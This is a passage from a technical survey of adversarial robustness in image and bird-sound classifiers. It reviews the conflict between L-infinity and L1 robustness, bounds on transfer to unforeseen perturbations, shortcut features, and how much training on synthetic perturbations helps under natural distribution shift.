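An attacker who can change every feature by up to $2\eta$, or 0.06, can shift the means of all the weak features from 0.03 times the label to −0.03 times the label, so that they look exactly like those of the other class. This L-infinity attack cannot reverse the strong feature, which would take a change of 2. An attacker with an L1 budget of 2 can reverse the strong feature, but shifting all the weak ones would take a total change of 600. A classifier that uses only $x_0$ therefore resists the L-infinity attack and fails against the L1 attack, while a classifier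 that uses only the sum does the opposite.

According to the theorem, no combination of features avoids this dilemma. Let $R(f; S)$ be the error rate of a classifier $f$ under the worst change in $S$, with $S_\infty$ and $S_1$ for the two attackers' sets. Then for every $f$

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[R(f; S_\infty) + R(f; S_1)\big] \;\geq\; \tfrac{1}{2}$$

A classifier that always answers $+1$ does equally well.

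In the proof, the L-infinity attacker alters an input labelled $+1$ so that it has a strong feature typical of $+1$ and weak features typical of $-1$. The L1 attacker produces exactly the same distribution by reversing the strong feature of an input labelled $-1$. The two cases are indistinguishable to the classifier, so any prediction is right for one and wrong for the other. Let $p$ be the probability that it predicts $+1$ on such inputs, and $q$ the probability that it predicts $+1$ on inputs with a strong feature typical of $-1$ and weak features typical of $+1$. Its accuracy is $\tfrac12(1 + p - q)$ under the L-infinity attack and $\tfrac12(1 + q - p)$ under the L1 attack, so the two accuracies always add up to 1.

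Tramèr and Boneh proved a similar result for L-infinity changes combined with small rotations and shifts. The features lie on a grid, like pixels, and the attacker can move the strong feature to any of $N$ positions, where it is hard to distinguish from the weak ones. A classifier that ignores all those positions depends on the weak features, which L-infinity changes can override. The average error is at least one half minus a term that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$. Shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction give $N = 49$.

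These theorems prove that a conflict can come from the data instead of the training method, but they do not show that this happens with photographs. The proof for the two norm balls requires every informative feature to be vulnerable to one of the attackers, so it would fail if the data had an informative feature that neither could change. People still recognize photographs after small changes of both kinds, which suggests that photographs contain such features. Tramèr and Boneh also caution that their distributions are much simpler than real data.

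### Conflict on real images

In their experiments, the conflict was much milder on CIFAR10. The table gives accuracies in per cent on 1,000 test images, with an L-infinity limit of 4/255 and an L1 limit of 2,000/255, or about 7.8.

| Trained against | Unchanged images | L-infinity | L1 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| L-infinity only | 92.0 | 71.0 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
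| L1 only | 90.8 | 53.4 | 66.2 | 53.1 |
| Both, maximum method | 91.2 | 65.7 | 62.5 | 61.1 |

Training on L1 changes gave 53.4% accuracy on L-infinity changes and 66.2% on L1 changes, which would be impossible if the conflict were as strict as in the theorem. Models trained on both types scored about 5 points lower on L-infinity and 4 points lower on L1 than models trained on that type alone. Some of this gap may come from the limits of the network or the training, since the jointly trained models classified every training image correctly under attack but did much worse on new images. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that these models may have memorized more because they failed to find features robust to both attacks.

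The conflict was more severe on the handwritten digits of MNIST. After the network was trained against L-infinity changes of up to 0.3, its first layer mostly responded to whether a pixel value exceeded a threshold of about 0.3 or 0.7. Most pixels in these images are either 0 or 1, so an L-infinity attacker can rarely push one across a threshold. Thresholding therefore works very well against L-infinity attacks but poorly against L1 and L2 attacks, which can concentrate the change on a few pixels and easily push them across.

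The thresholds also made L-infinity robustness falsely appear to transfer strongly to L2 when the network was tested only with a gradient attack. Small changes to a black pixel have almost no effect on the output until the pixel crosses the threshold, so the gradient does not indicate which pixels to change. Under projected gradient descent with L2 changes, the network seemed to keep 78.1% accuracy. An attack that uses only the network's answers reduced this to 14.0%, and all the L2 attacks together reduced it to 11.3%.

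A model trained on two families of perturbations can also still be vulnerable to mixtures of them. Tramèr and Boneh tested an attacker who divides the budget between families, such as by combining a half-size rotation with a half-size L-infinity change. On CIFAR10, a model trained on both families was 65.7% accurate when the attacker had to choose one and 56.0% when the attacker could mix them. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 62.6%. Mixing L-infinity and L1 changes reduced accuracy by only 3 points on CIFAR10. This is close to their result for linear classifiers, where they proved that a classifier that withstands each of two norm balls also withstands every such mixture of them.

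### Features that stay steady across both sets

Conflict explains why transfer can fail, but a theory also has to explain why it often succeeds. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, consider a network trained on a set $S$ and then attacked from a larger set $T$ that contains $S$. They split the network into an extractor $h$, which turns an image into a list of features, and a classifier $g$, which turns the features into an answer. The variation of $h$ over a set $N$ is the largest difference between the features of any two images in $N(x)$, averaged over the data:

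$$\mathcal{V}(h, N) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\; \max_{x_1, x_2 \in N(x)} \|h(x_1) - h(x_2)\|_2$$

Let $L_S$ and $L_T$ be the average worst-case losses over the two sets. Their bound is

$$L_T(f) - L_S(f) \;\leq\; \rho\,\sigma\;\mathcal{V}(h, T)$$

where $\sigma$ limits how fast the output of $g$ can change with the features, and $\rho$ limits how fast the loss can change with that output. The reasoning is short. The worst image in $T(x)$ and the original image both lie in $T(x)$, so their features differ by at most the variation on that image. Their losses then differ by at most $\rho\sigma$ times as much, and the worst loss in $S(x)$ is at least the loss on the original.

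The right-hand side still depends on $T$, which the designer does not know during training. Dai and colleagues therefore introduce an expansion function $s$, which links the two sets. It must increase with its argument, never fall below it, and approach zero as its argument does. For every extractor that the chosen type of network can produce, it must also satisfy

$$\mathcal{V}(h, T) \;\leq\; s\big(\mathcal{V}(h, S)\big)$$

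If such a function exists, making the features vary less over $S$ lowers the upper bound on the gap for $T$, even if the designer never sees an image from $T$.

Dai and colleagues proved that an expansion function exists for linear extractors when $S$ is a norm ball and $T$ adds another norm ball, provided that the extractor's sensitivity does not differ too much between directions. This makes sense because norm balls extend in every direction, so an extractor that varies little over one cannot vary wildly over another. For neural networks, they only measured variation, using 315 saved versions of a ResNet-18 from 15 training runs and four pairs of sets made from L-infinity and L2 balls. For each pair, a straight line with a fairly small slope lay above all the points. They say it is still unclear whether an expansion function exists for neural networks, and that the bound can be quite loose.

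Expansion functions do not always exist. If $S(x)$ contains only the original image, every extractor has zero variation over $S$, however much its features vary over $T$. Narrow parametric families have the same problem. Suppose $S$ changes an image only along one direction, such as the amount of fog, and $T$ adds a direction for mud. If an extractor's features do not change with fog but change greatly with mud, its variation is zero over $S$ and large over $T$, so no expansion function can relate the two.

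The condition is also impossible to check for a set that nobody has described, because computing $\mathcal{V}(h, T)$ means searching $T(x)$ for the two images whose features differ most. A tester can run this search for warps or recolouring, but not for an unlisted factor. Assuming that the condition holds means assuming that features that are steady under the listed changes are also steady under the unlisted ones, which is most of what the designer wanted to establish. The bound therefore explains transfer between known sets well but provides no assurance about unknown ones.

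It does suggest a training method. Variation regularization adds a penalty to the usual worst-case loss:

$$\max_{x' \in S(x)} L\big(f(x'), y\big) \;+\; \lambda \max_{x', x'' \in S(x)} \|h(x') - h(x'')\|_2$$

For a ResNet-18 trained on L2 changes to CIFAR10, the penalty raised accuracy from 0.8% to 34.4% when the attacker could also use small warps, while accuracy on unchanged images fell from 88.5% to 85.2%. With L-infinity training, accuracy on the same test rose from 4.4% to 18.6%, but accuracy on unchanged images fell by 10 points. When the attacker could add L2 changes of size 1, accuracy went from 24.9% to 24.4%, so steadier features did not help there. This is consistent with the theory, because each new set can have its own expansion function, or none.

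### Changes that resemble each other

Comparing the changes made to images can also help predict transfer. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, compared them by spatial frequency. The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies describe gradual variation across the image, such as a bright sky above a dark road, and high frequencies describe fine detail that varies from pixel to pixel. Natural images have most of their energy in the low frequencies. Random noise spreads its energy evenly across frequencies, so relative to a natural image it adds mainly fine detail, while fog and contrast changes act mostly on the low frequencies.

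Yin and colleagues compared networks on CIFAR-10-C, a set of corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The table gives some of the networks' accuracies in per cent, averaged over five severities of each corruption. AutoAugment is a mixture of image edits that Ekin Cubuk, a member of the team, had earlier tuned with other researchers for accuracy on unchanged images. The team removed its brightness and contrast edits because CIFAR-10-C also includes those changes.

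| Images | Ordinary training | Training with random noise | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 | 96.9 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 82.8 | 78.3 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 76.2 |
| Pixelation | 73.2 | 89.8 | 85.3 | 70.7 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 94.6 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 77.0 | 95.3 |

Noise training and adversarial training both helped considerably with noise, glass blur and pixelation, and both hurt on fog. Noise training also clearly hurt on contrast, where it lost 25 points. Adversarial training lost only 5 points on contrast, less than the 9 it lost on unchanged images, but at the highest severity its accuracy was 55.3%, compared with 85.7% for ordinary training.

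Yin and colleagues supported the explanation more directly by adding single-frequency wave patterns to the images. Both kinds of training made networks much less sensitive to high frequencies but slightly more sensitive to the very lowest. Filtering out fine detail before the image reached the network had a similar effect, improving accuracy on noise and blur but reducing it on fog and contrast. Networks do use fine detail when they can. A network trained and tested on ImageNet photographs with only the high frequencies left, which people can barely see, was more than 50% accurate. A network that learns to ignore this detail has to depend more on the low frequencies, which fog disturbs.

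This explanation would suggest that training with low-frequency noise prepares a network for fog, but Yin and colleagues found that it made accuracy worse. They used noise whose average strength at every frequency matched that of the fog corruption. Accuracy on the thickest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%, and it also fell at every other severity, even though the network had become more robust to low-frequency waves. They suggest that networks can learn to ignore fine detail more easily than low frequencies, which contain most of the content of a natural image. Matching the strength of each wave also leaves out how the waves line up, which determines whether the result looks like fog or random blotches. Frequency therefore predicts transfer well among noise-like changes but not reliably for fog. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) also found, in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer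 Vision Models*, that the frequencies to which a model is sensitive depend on its dataset, training method and architecture, so the pattern varies between networks.

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, measured resemblance more generally. They studied augmentations, which are random edits that developers apply to training images. To describe an edit or a corruption $t$, they averaged the change it causes in the last hidden layer of an ordinary network, which gives a list of numbers $f(t)$. The minimal sample distance between an augmentation scheme and a corruption is then

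$$d_{\text{MSD}} = \min_{a \in \mathbb{A}} \big\| f(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)] \big\|$$

where $\mathbb{A}$ is a large sample of edits from the scheme and $c$ ranges over random versions of the corruption. The formula uses the closest edit and not the average one because a network needs only a few relevant examples. When they trained a network on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise (scattered bright and dark pixels), its error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it.

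They tested the idea with 512 schemes, made from every combination of nine basic edits. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between distance and error exceeded 0.6. Some of the similarities are not obvious from the names of the edits. For example, overlaying shifted copies of a picture produces something like motion blur, so a scheme can train a network to handle blur even if none of its edits is a blur. The distance predicted errors poorly for brightness, and it failed on fog for AutoAugment.

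If resemblance explains the gains, they should shrink on corruptions that do not resemble the usual ones. Mintun and colleagues generated 30 new corruptions and kept the ten that differed most from ImageNet-C, adjusting their severity to make them as hard as ImageNet-C for a standard ResNet-50. They chose the ten before looking at any results for the augmentations. Compared with standard training, Patch Gaussian, which adds noise in square patches, reduced the error by 8.8 percentage points on the old corruptions and 1.1 on the new ones. AugMix reduced it by 8.9 and 5.3 points, and the strongest method, which combined AugMix with another augmentation, by 17.1 and 9.4. Five robust models that do not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent decline, so the new corruptions were not simply harder for every model.

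Both studies support using varied training edits. AutoAugment had the best average accuracy in the comparison by Yin and colleagues, and the broader schemes kept more of their gains in the test by Mintun and colleagues, probably because a varied scheme is more likely to include something close to a new corruption. Adding dissimilar edits also reduced accuracy only slightly as long as a similar one remained. But computing the distance requires examples of the corruption, so designers can use it to explain why a network coped with motion blur, but not to judge how close the training edits come to a factor that nobody has recorded. Most of this evidence concerns random edits, so it may not apply fully to worst-case training.

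### When an unlisted feature takes over

The drop in accuracy on fog after noise training is one case of a more general and worrying problem, in which a network loses a useful feature and becomes easier to fool through another feature that nobody listed. An example with three features shows how this can happen.

Suppose a road-sign classifier uses three independent features, each with variance 1. The core feature, perhaps the lettering, has a mean of 1 times the label. A listed feature, such as fine texture that noise can disturb, has a mean of 2 times the label. An unlisted feature also has a mean of 2 times the label: the kind of junction behind the sign, say, which happens to go with stop signs in the training data. The most accurate linear classifier has weights proportional to the means, $w = (1, 2, 2)$. If the means in deployment are $m$ times the label, its accuracy is

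$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{w \cdot m}{\|w\|}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Under training conditions this is $\Phi(9/3)$, or 99.9%.

Suppose an adversary can shift the listed feature by up to 4. The worst shift changes its mean from 2 to −2 times the label, so any positive weight on it lowers robust accuracy, and a negative weight lowers it more. Robust training therefore sets this weight to 0 and leaves $w = (1, 0, 2)$. The table compares the two classifiers when a feature reverses in deployment, meaning that its mean changes sign.

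| Feature that reverses | Accuracy before robust training (%) | Accuracy after it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 98.7 |
| Listed | 63.1 | 98.7 |
| Unlisted | 63.1 | 9.0 |
| Both | 1.0 | 9.0 |

Training works as intended when the listed feature reverses. When the unlisted feature reverses, training lowers accuracy from 63% to 9%. This happens because training removed the listed feature's influence, which had been outweighing the unlisted feature's. Training did not increase the unlisted feature's influence relative to the core feature, since the ratio of core to unlisted weights is 1 to 2 in both classifiers.

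The harm depends on the size of the listed set. If the adversary can shift the listed feature by only 1, robust training keeps a weight of 1 on it, and accuracy is 34% instead of 9% when the unlisted feature reverses. Similarly, in the earlier result, stronger L-infinity training raised robustness to L-infinity changes and lowered robustness to other families.

The example also shows how Dai and colleagues' bound can fail to help. If the extractor is the weighted sum and each set shifts one feature by up to 4 in either direction, robust training reduces the variation over the listed set from 16 to 0 but leaves the variation over the unlisted set at 16.

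The value of robust training depends on how often each feature reverses. The earlier calculation of total error kept the unlisted error rate fixed or let it fall, but here training raises it from 37% to 91%. If the listed feature reverses in 10% of inputs and the two features never reverse together, robust training lowers total error only if the unlisted feature reverses in less than about 4.8% of inputs.

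Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, analyses a very similar model, with features that take only two values. Training on edited images removes the classifier's dependence on some shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but may not do so later. Let $s_c$ be the strength of the core feature and $s_j$ that of shortcut $j$. When the shortcuts in a group $F$ reverse, the classifier is right exactly if

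$$M(F) = s_c + \sum_{j \in U} r_j\, s_j > 0$$

where $U$ contains the shortcuts that the edits do not cover, and $r_j$ is $-1$ for a shortcut that reverses and $+1$ for any other. Covering one more shortcut $j$ that still agrees with the label lowers this margin by $s_j$. It turns a right answer into a wrong one exactly when $0 < M(F) \leq s_j$. In the road-sign example the corresponding strengths are 1, 4 and 4, so the margin with the unlisted feature reversed drops from 1 to −3.

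Alavi also proves that accuracy on the worst group never falls as coverage grows, where each group is defined by which shortcuts are reversed. In the road-sign example, worst-group accuracy rises from 1% to 9%. A designer who fears that every shortcut will reverse at once therefore has reason to cover as many as possible, though this can lower accuracy on inputs where only one reverses. Alavi discloses that AI tools helped draft the proofs, but the margin rule is short enough to check by hand.

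Experiments with deep networks mostly followed these predictions. In one, Alavi added eight artificial shortcuts to photographs of cats and dogs, then trained networks on edits that removed the networks' dependence on four of the shortcuts. Accuracy fell by an average of 42 points on the 15 groups where only shortcuts from the other four were reversed. It fell significantly in 11 of these groups and improved in none. The core task was hard for these networks, which made the shortcuts unusually important.

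The harm was smaller in a test with birds pasted onto photographs of land or water, sometimes with a watermark. Training with edits to the background alone lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% when only the watermark's link to the label was reversed. Training with edits to the watermark alone lowered it from 91.9% to 86.2% when only the background's link was reversed. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 66.5% to 98.2% when the edits covered both. All these networks trained on random edits rather than on the worst edit in a set, so the results are indirect evidence about adversarial training.

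*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) had described the same pattern in methods designed to remove shortcuts. Each image in its UrbanCars dataset shows a car against a background and beside another object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In the training images, the background and the object each match the type of car 95% of the time. Both are unusual in only 0.25% of the images, and Li and colleagues note that accuracy on the worst group mainly reflects this rare case. They therefore also measure the drop in accuracy when only the background or only the object is unusual, which can show that a method has reduced reliance on one but increased reliance on the other. Alavi reports that, on UrbanCars, a method that gives extra weight to images an earlier model got wrong eliminated the drop for unusual backgrounds but increased the drop for unusual objects to 16.4 points.

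Li and colleagues also found a shortcut in ImageNet that is a good example of an unlisted factor. Many training photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, apparently because carton factories had posted the photographs. Adding a similar watermark to every test image lowered the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 from 76.1% to 49.4%, as the network mistook many other objects for cartons. Very large training collections did not eliminate the problem. The watermark still raised accuracy on cartons by 12 to 16 points in versions of CLIP, an image model trained on at least hundreds of millions of captioned pictures.

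Their own remedy trains the network with a separate augmentation for each shortcut, so it requires a list of the shortcuts. They note that removing shortcuts without any assumptions about them is impossible in theory. Standard tests have the same limitation. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) observes that they mainly confirm that a model avoids the known shortcuts, not that it uses meaningful features. For example, a road-sign classifier that had switched from texture to the type of junction would pass a test on noisy images with 98.7% accuracy.

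## Transfer from synthetic perturbations to real deployment shift

Photographs from unfamiliar junctions could expose the classifier's switch from texture to junction type, because the stop signs in them may stand at a different kind of junction. A natural distribution shift can disturb features that nobody listed, so it tests the transfer premise better than the attacks in *OODRobustBench*, all of which somebody had to write. Norm-ball training has mostly failed to help image classifiers on natural photographs, and varied random edits have helped with some shifts but not others. The best positive result for adversarial training comes from birdsong recordings.

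### Accuracy beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts

A model that does well on new photographs may simply be a better classifier overall. To separate the two, Rohan Taori and colleagues, in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, compared each model with ordinary models of the same accuracy. Let $\mathrm{acc}_1(f)$ be the accuracy of model $f$ on the standard test set and $\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$ its accuracy on the shifted one. Let $\beta(x)$ be the shifted accuracy that ordinary models typically reach when their standard accuracy is $x$. The effective robustness of $f$ is

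$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

They estimated $\beta$ from 78 models trained on ImageNet with no special attention to robustness. They converted each accuracy $x$ to log odds, $\log\frac{x}{1-x}$, and fitted a straight line. The conversion matters because a gain of three points is much harder at 95% than at 60%.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shift lowers the log odds of every ordinary model by 0.6. A model with 76% standard accuracy has odds of 0.76 to 0.24, or 3.17. Multiplying by $e^{-0.6}$ gives 1.74, or 63.5% accuracy on the shifted set. Adversarial training lowers the model's standard accuracy to 60%, and the retrained model scores 50% on the shifted set. An ordinary model with 60% standard accuracy would score 45.2%, so the retrained model's effective robustness is 4.8 points.

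The method still lowers accuracy on the shifted set from 63.5% to 50%. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is the accuracy on the shifted set with the method minus the accuracy without it, or −13.5 points here. They consider a method useful only if its effective robustness and relative robustness are both positive.

### 204 models on real photographs

The 2020 study tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions. Of these models, 86 used a robustness method, such as adversarial training or special image edits, and 30 were trained on much more data than ImageNet contains. Seven of the test sets contained only unedited images. ImageNetV2 repeats the original ImageNet collection procedure with new photographs, ObjectNet shows household objects in unusual positions, and four sets come from videos. The seventh, ImageNet-A, contains photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified.

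Ordinary accuracy predicted shifted accuracy very well among the ordinary models, with a linear fit giving an $r^2$ of 1.00 on ImageNetV2 and 0.95 on ObjectNet. Most robustness methods did not raise a model's accuracy much above the fitted line. Among the other models, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to synthetic corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to norm-ball attacks. Taori and colleagues reached similar conclusions for the other natural shifts.

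Robustness to some individual corruptions predicted natural robustness better than the averages did. For example, robustness to brightness changes and Gaussian blur correlated with robustness on new datasets. But models trained on either corruption were not substantially more robust on those datasets, so a designer could not use the correlation to improve a model.

ImageNetV2 may be a poor test of robustness. When ordinary accuracy explains nearly all the differences between models, little remains for a robustness method to change. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, also cite an estimate that correcting for biases in how ImageNetV2's makers selected images would shrink the usual drop of 11 to 14 points to 3.6. The weak correlations on ImageNetV2 are therefore little evidence about fog or mud, which alter an image far more than repeating the same collection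 procedure does.

Norm-ball training did help with one kind of natural change. In two of the video tests, a frame counts as correct only if the model also classifies the nearby frames correctly, within a window of about 20. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on the first set and 4.9 on the second. Neighbouring frames look almost the same to a person, so they are the natural changes in the study most like the small changes in a norm ball. This fits the earlier evidence that robustness transfers best between similar changes. Adversarially trained ResNet-50s were still less accurate than the undefended network, by an average of 8.5 points on the first set and 0.7 on the second, because adversarial training had reduced their ordinary accuracy so much.

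### Where random edits helped with real images

Hendrycks and colleagues disputed the idea that methods developed on synthetic changes cannot help with natural ones. They collected four new datasets, including 1,000 Flickr photographs found by searching for an object's name plus the word "blurry". They also introduced DeepAugment, which passes a training image through a network that normally compresses or sharpens pictures, while randomly disturbing that network's weights and signals. This produces a strangely distorted picture of the same object.

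The table compares error rates in per cent for a ResNet-50 on four synthetic blurs and on the real blurry photographs.

| Training | Synthetic blur | Real blur |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65 | 58.7 |
| L-infinity adversarial training | 74 | 71.6 |
| AugMix | 54 | 54.4 |
| DeepAugment | 55 | 54.2 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 45 | 51.7 |

The combined method reduced error on real blur by 7 points, although its error on unchanged ImageNet images was slightly higher than with ordinary training. Better accuracy on unchanged images therefore can't explain the gain, so this is real transfer from edited to natural images. But the gain is only about a third of the 20-point gain on synthetic blur. Testing on edited images could show which method is better and still greatly overstate how much it will help on natural ones.

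Real blur is also a fairly easy case for transfer, because AugMix's blended copies can resemble motion blur. Adversarial training did far worse, and much of the gap comes from its higher error on unchanged ImageNet images (46.2%, compared with 23.9% for ordinary training).

A second dataset, ImageNet-R, contains 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. The combined edits lowered a ResNet-50's error on it from 63.9% to 53.2%, while L-infinity training raised the error to 68.6%. But Taori and colleagues found that another adversarially trained network, with extra layers to remove noise from its features, was 5.7 points more accurate on ImageNet-R than the same network without this treatment. Norm-ball training can therefore help some network designs recognize renditions, perhaps because it reduces reliance on fine texture, which cartoons lack.

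Synthetic edits helped little on the other two datasets. In one, networks must identify the type of business from Google Street View pictures of shop fronts. Hendrycks and colleagues trained networks on pictures taken in the United States, Mexico and Canada in 2019 with a newer camera, then tested them with one condition changed at a time. An ordinary ResNet-50 had an error of 27.2% under the training conditions, 28.6% with an older camera, about 28% in earlier years and 56.7% in France. AugMix lowered the error in France to 55.4%, while DeepAugment raised it to 59.1%.

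French shop fronts differ from Mexican ones in architecture and design, and no edit in AugMix turns a Mexican pharmacy into a French one. As with Goldwasser and colleagues' lung scans, the new image is not a changed version of any old one. The designer could easily have listed "country" as a factor but would still have had no function $A(x, d)$ for it.

Even editing training images to imitate a particular kind of variation may help little. In the fourth dataset, which contains clothing images, some test images show partly hidden garments. Random Erasing, which imitates this by deleting rectangles from the training images, raised the score on heavily hidden garments from 41.2 to 42.6. Style transfer, which repaints photographs to look like artworks, raised it to 43.2.

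Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that no method they tested helped consistently across all the shifts. Their findings are closer to those of Taori and colleagues than either paper's wording suggests. Both studies found that varied edits help with renditions, and neither found a synthetic method that helps generally. Robustness from the edits carried over to real blur and to renditions, but hardly at all to French shop fronts.

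### Adversarial training and reliance on backgrounds

ObjectNet and the shop fronts change what surrounds or accompanies an object, and norm-ball training may make a model depend more on such things. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, analysed a linear model that predicts a number $Y$ from features $X$ with weights $\theta$. Core features determine $Y$, while spurious ones are only correlated with it. If an attacker can add any change $\delta$ of size at most $\epsilon$ in the $L_p$ norm, the worst squared error is

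$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \leq \epsilon} \big(Y - \langle X + \delta, \theta\rangle\big)^2 = \big(|Y - \langle X, \theta\rangle| + \epsilon\,\|\theta\|_q\big)^2, \qquad \tfrac{1}{p} + \tfrac{1}{q} = 1$$

Robust training therefore penalizes large weights, and the attacker's norm determines how their size is measured. Suppose a spurious feature is nearly a copy of a core one. Putting a weight of 1 on the core feature gives almost the same predictions as putting 0.5 on each. Against L2 attacks, $q$ is 2, and spreading the weight lowers its size from 1 to 0.71. Against L1 attacks, the size is the largest single weight, which falls to 0.5. Robust training then favors using the spurious feature, since the attacker has to divide the same budget between two features.

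Against L-infinity attacks, the size is the sum of the absolute weights, which stays at 1, so spreading brings no benefit. Shifting weight to a spurious feature does lower the penalty if that feature has a larger scale. If its values are three times as large as the core feature's, a weight of one third on it alone gives the same predictions and cuts the penalty by two thirds. Robust training therefore moves weight from the core feature to the spurious one, whereas in the earlier road-sign example it left the ratio of these weights unchanged.

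Moayeri and colleagues tested for this effect in twenty adversarially trained ResNets, half trained on L2 changes and half on L-infinity changes. One test placed objects on either a background from another picture of the same class or a random background. A ResNet-50 trained on L2 changes lost 18.9% of its accuracy when the backgrounds became random, compared with 9.7% for an ordinary one. Nine of the ten L2 models and five of the ten L-infinity models had a larger drop in percentage points than ordinary networks. Another test used pictures of birds pasted onto land or water. Breaking the usual match between bird and background hurt all ten L2 models and six L-infinity models more than ordinary networks. The linear theory predicts this difference between the norms.

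Their result on ObjectNet is harder to interpret. They divided each model's ObjectNet accuracy by its ImageNet accuracy and found a lower ratio for adversarially trained models, while the same ratio for synthetic corruptions stayed roughly constant. But lower standard accuracy alone can reduce this ratio. On the invented trend line above, an ordinary model with 76% standard accuracy keeps 84% of that accuracy under the shift, while one with 60% keeps 75%. ObjectNet also changes viewpoint and rotation, not just background. The tests with pasted backgrounds are stronger evidence because they change little else.

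A shortcut can improve a robustness score. Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR10 images so that half of the classes were usually slightly redder and the other half slightly greener. The more closely tint matched class in the training data, the more accurate the network was under attack, as long as the test images had the same tints. The same could happen in medicine. They note that models for detecting pneumonia and COVID-19 have relied on markers specific to one hospital. Robust accuracy measured at that hospital might be high partly because of the markers, in which case it would not carry over to another hospital.

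### Bird recordings from the field

Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) got much better results from adversarial training in *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*. They trained networks on recordings in which a person had usually captured one bird clearly. They then tested them on seven collections from stationary microphones in places such as the Amazon basin, Hawaii and the Sierra Nevada, where several species call at once over wind and other noise. The difference between the training and test recordings came from these natural recording conditions.

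The networks take a spectrogram as input, which shows how strong each pitch is at each moment. During training, a one-step attack changed every spectrogram value by up to 0.1 on a standardized scale, in the direction that raised the loss. The table gives the average score on the seven collections and the score on the Amazon recordings, which are particularly noisy. The score ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how well a network ranks clips that contain a species above clips that do not, averaged over species.

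| Network and training | Seven collections | Amazon basin |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, ordinary | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| ConvNeXt, adversarial | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| AudioProtoPNet, ordinary | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| AudioProtoPNet, adversarial | 0.42 | 0.32 |

These gains are moderate, but they came on unchanged recordings from new places. Relative robustness was positive by Taori and colleagues' standard, which adversarially trained image classifiers seldom achieved. Ordinary training already included background noise, masking of pitches and other random edits, so adversarial training added a benefit that these edits had not provided. The gain was close to zero on two of the collections, one of which the ordinary networks already handled well.

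The reason for the gain is less clear, because the method also perturbed the network's own weights, a separate technique for improving performance on new data, and the ordinary networks had neither part of the method. Heinrich and colleagues also chose the size of the perturbation using another collection of field recordings. A designer worried about an unlisted factor has no such recordings of it, although most of the sizes Heinrich and colleagues tried gave similar results on that collection.

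The adversarially trained networks recognized birds better in new places, but robustness inside the perturbation set is very unlikely to be the reason. A ten-step attack with changes of up to 0.05, half the size allowed in training, cut every network's score to less than a fifth of its normal value. The attack seems to have worked here as an unusually effective training edit. The result therefore favours adversarial training as a method but doesn't show that a worst-case guarantee extends to natural sound.

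The bird training sets were also smaller than ImageNet, with at most 500 recordings per species. Heinrich and colleagues cite studies in which adversarial training harms ordinary performance mainly when data are plentiful. They caution that the benefit may not carry over directly even to other kinds of sound, such as the noise of faulty machinery.

### Broad training data as a rival to perturbation sets

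The most consistent exception in the study by Taori and colleagues was training on larger and more varied datasets, but the gains on ImageNetV2 were small. NoisyStudent, a large network trained on 300 million additional images, lost 7.5 points of accuracy there. An ordinary model of the same initial accuracy would lose 8.6, so NoisyStudent's effective robustness was 1.1 points.

Extra data sometimes made a very large difference on harder shifts. The next table gives results from Hendrycks and colleagues for a large ResNeXt-101 network trained on ImageNet alone, trained on ImageNet with the combined edits, or pretrained on a billion Instagram pictures with their hashtags. The corruption score is the network's error relative to AlexNet's, which is set to 100. The other columns are error rates in per cent.

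| Training | Unchanged images | Synthetic corruptions | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 20.7 | 66.7 | 57.5 | 89.8 |
| ImageNet with combined edits | 20.1 | 44.5 | 47.9 | 88.5 |
| Instagram, then ImageNet | 17.8 | 51.7 | 24.2 | 54.6 |

Edits outperformed using a thousand times more labelled data on synthetic corruptions, but did far worse on both sets of natural images. Anyone who chose between the two methods by corruption scores would have picked the worse one for these natural images.

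The Instagram-trained network may do better on ImageNet-R because its training data already included plenty of paintings and drawings, which ImageNet's annotators were told to exclude. Hendrycks and colleagues write that they could not determine whether ImageNet-R was a real shift for this network without examining its training images. When they instead pretrained a ResNet-50 on a larger version of ImageNet, with about ten times as many labelled images, its error on ImageNet-R fell by only 1.1 points.

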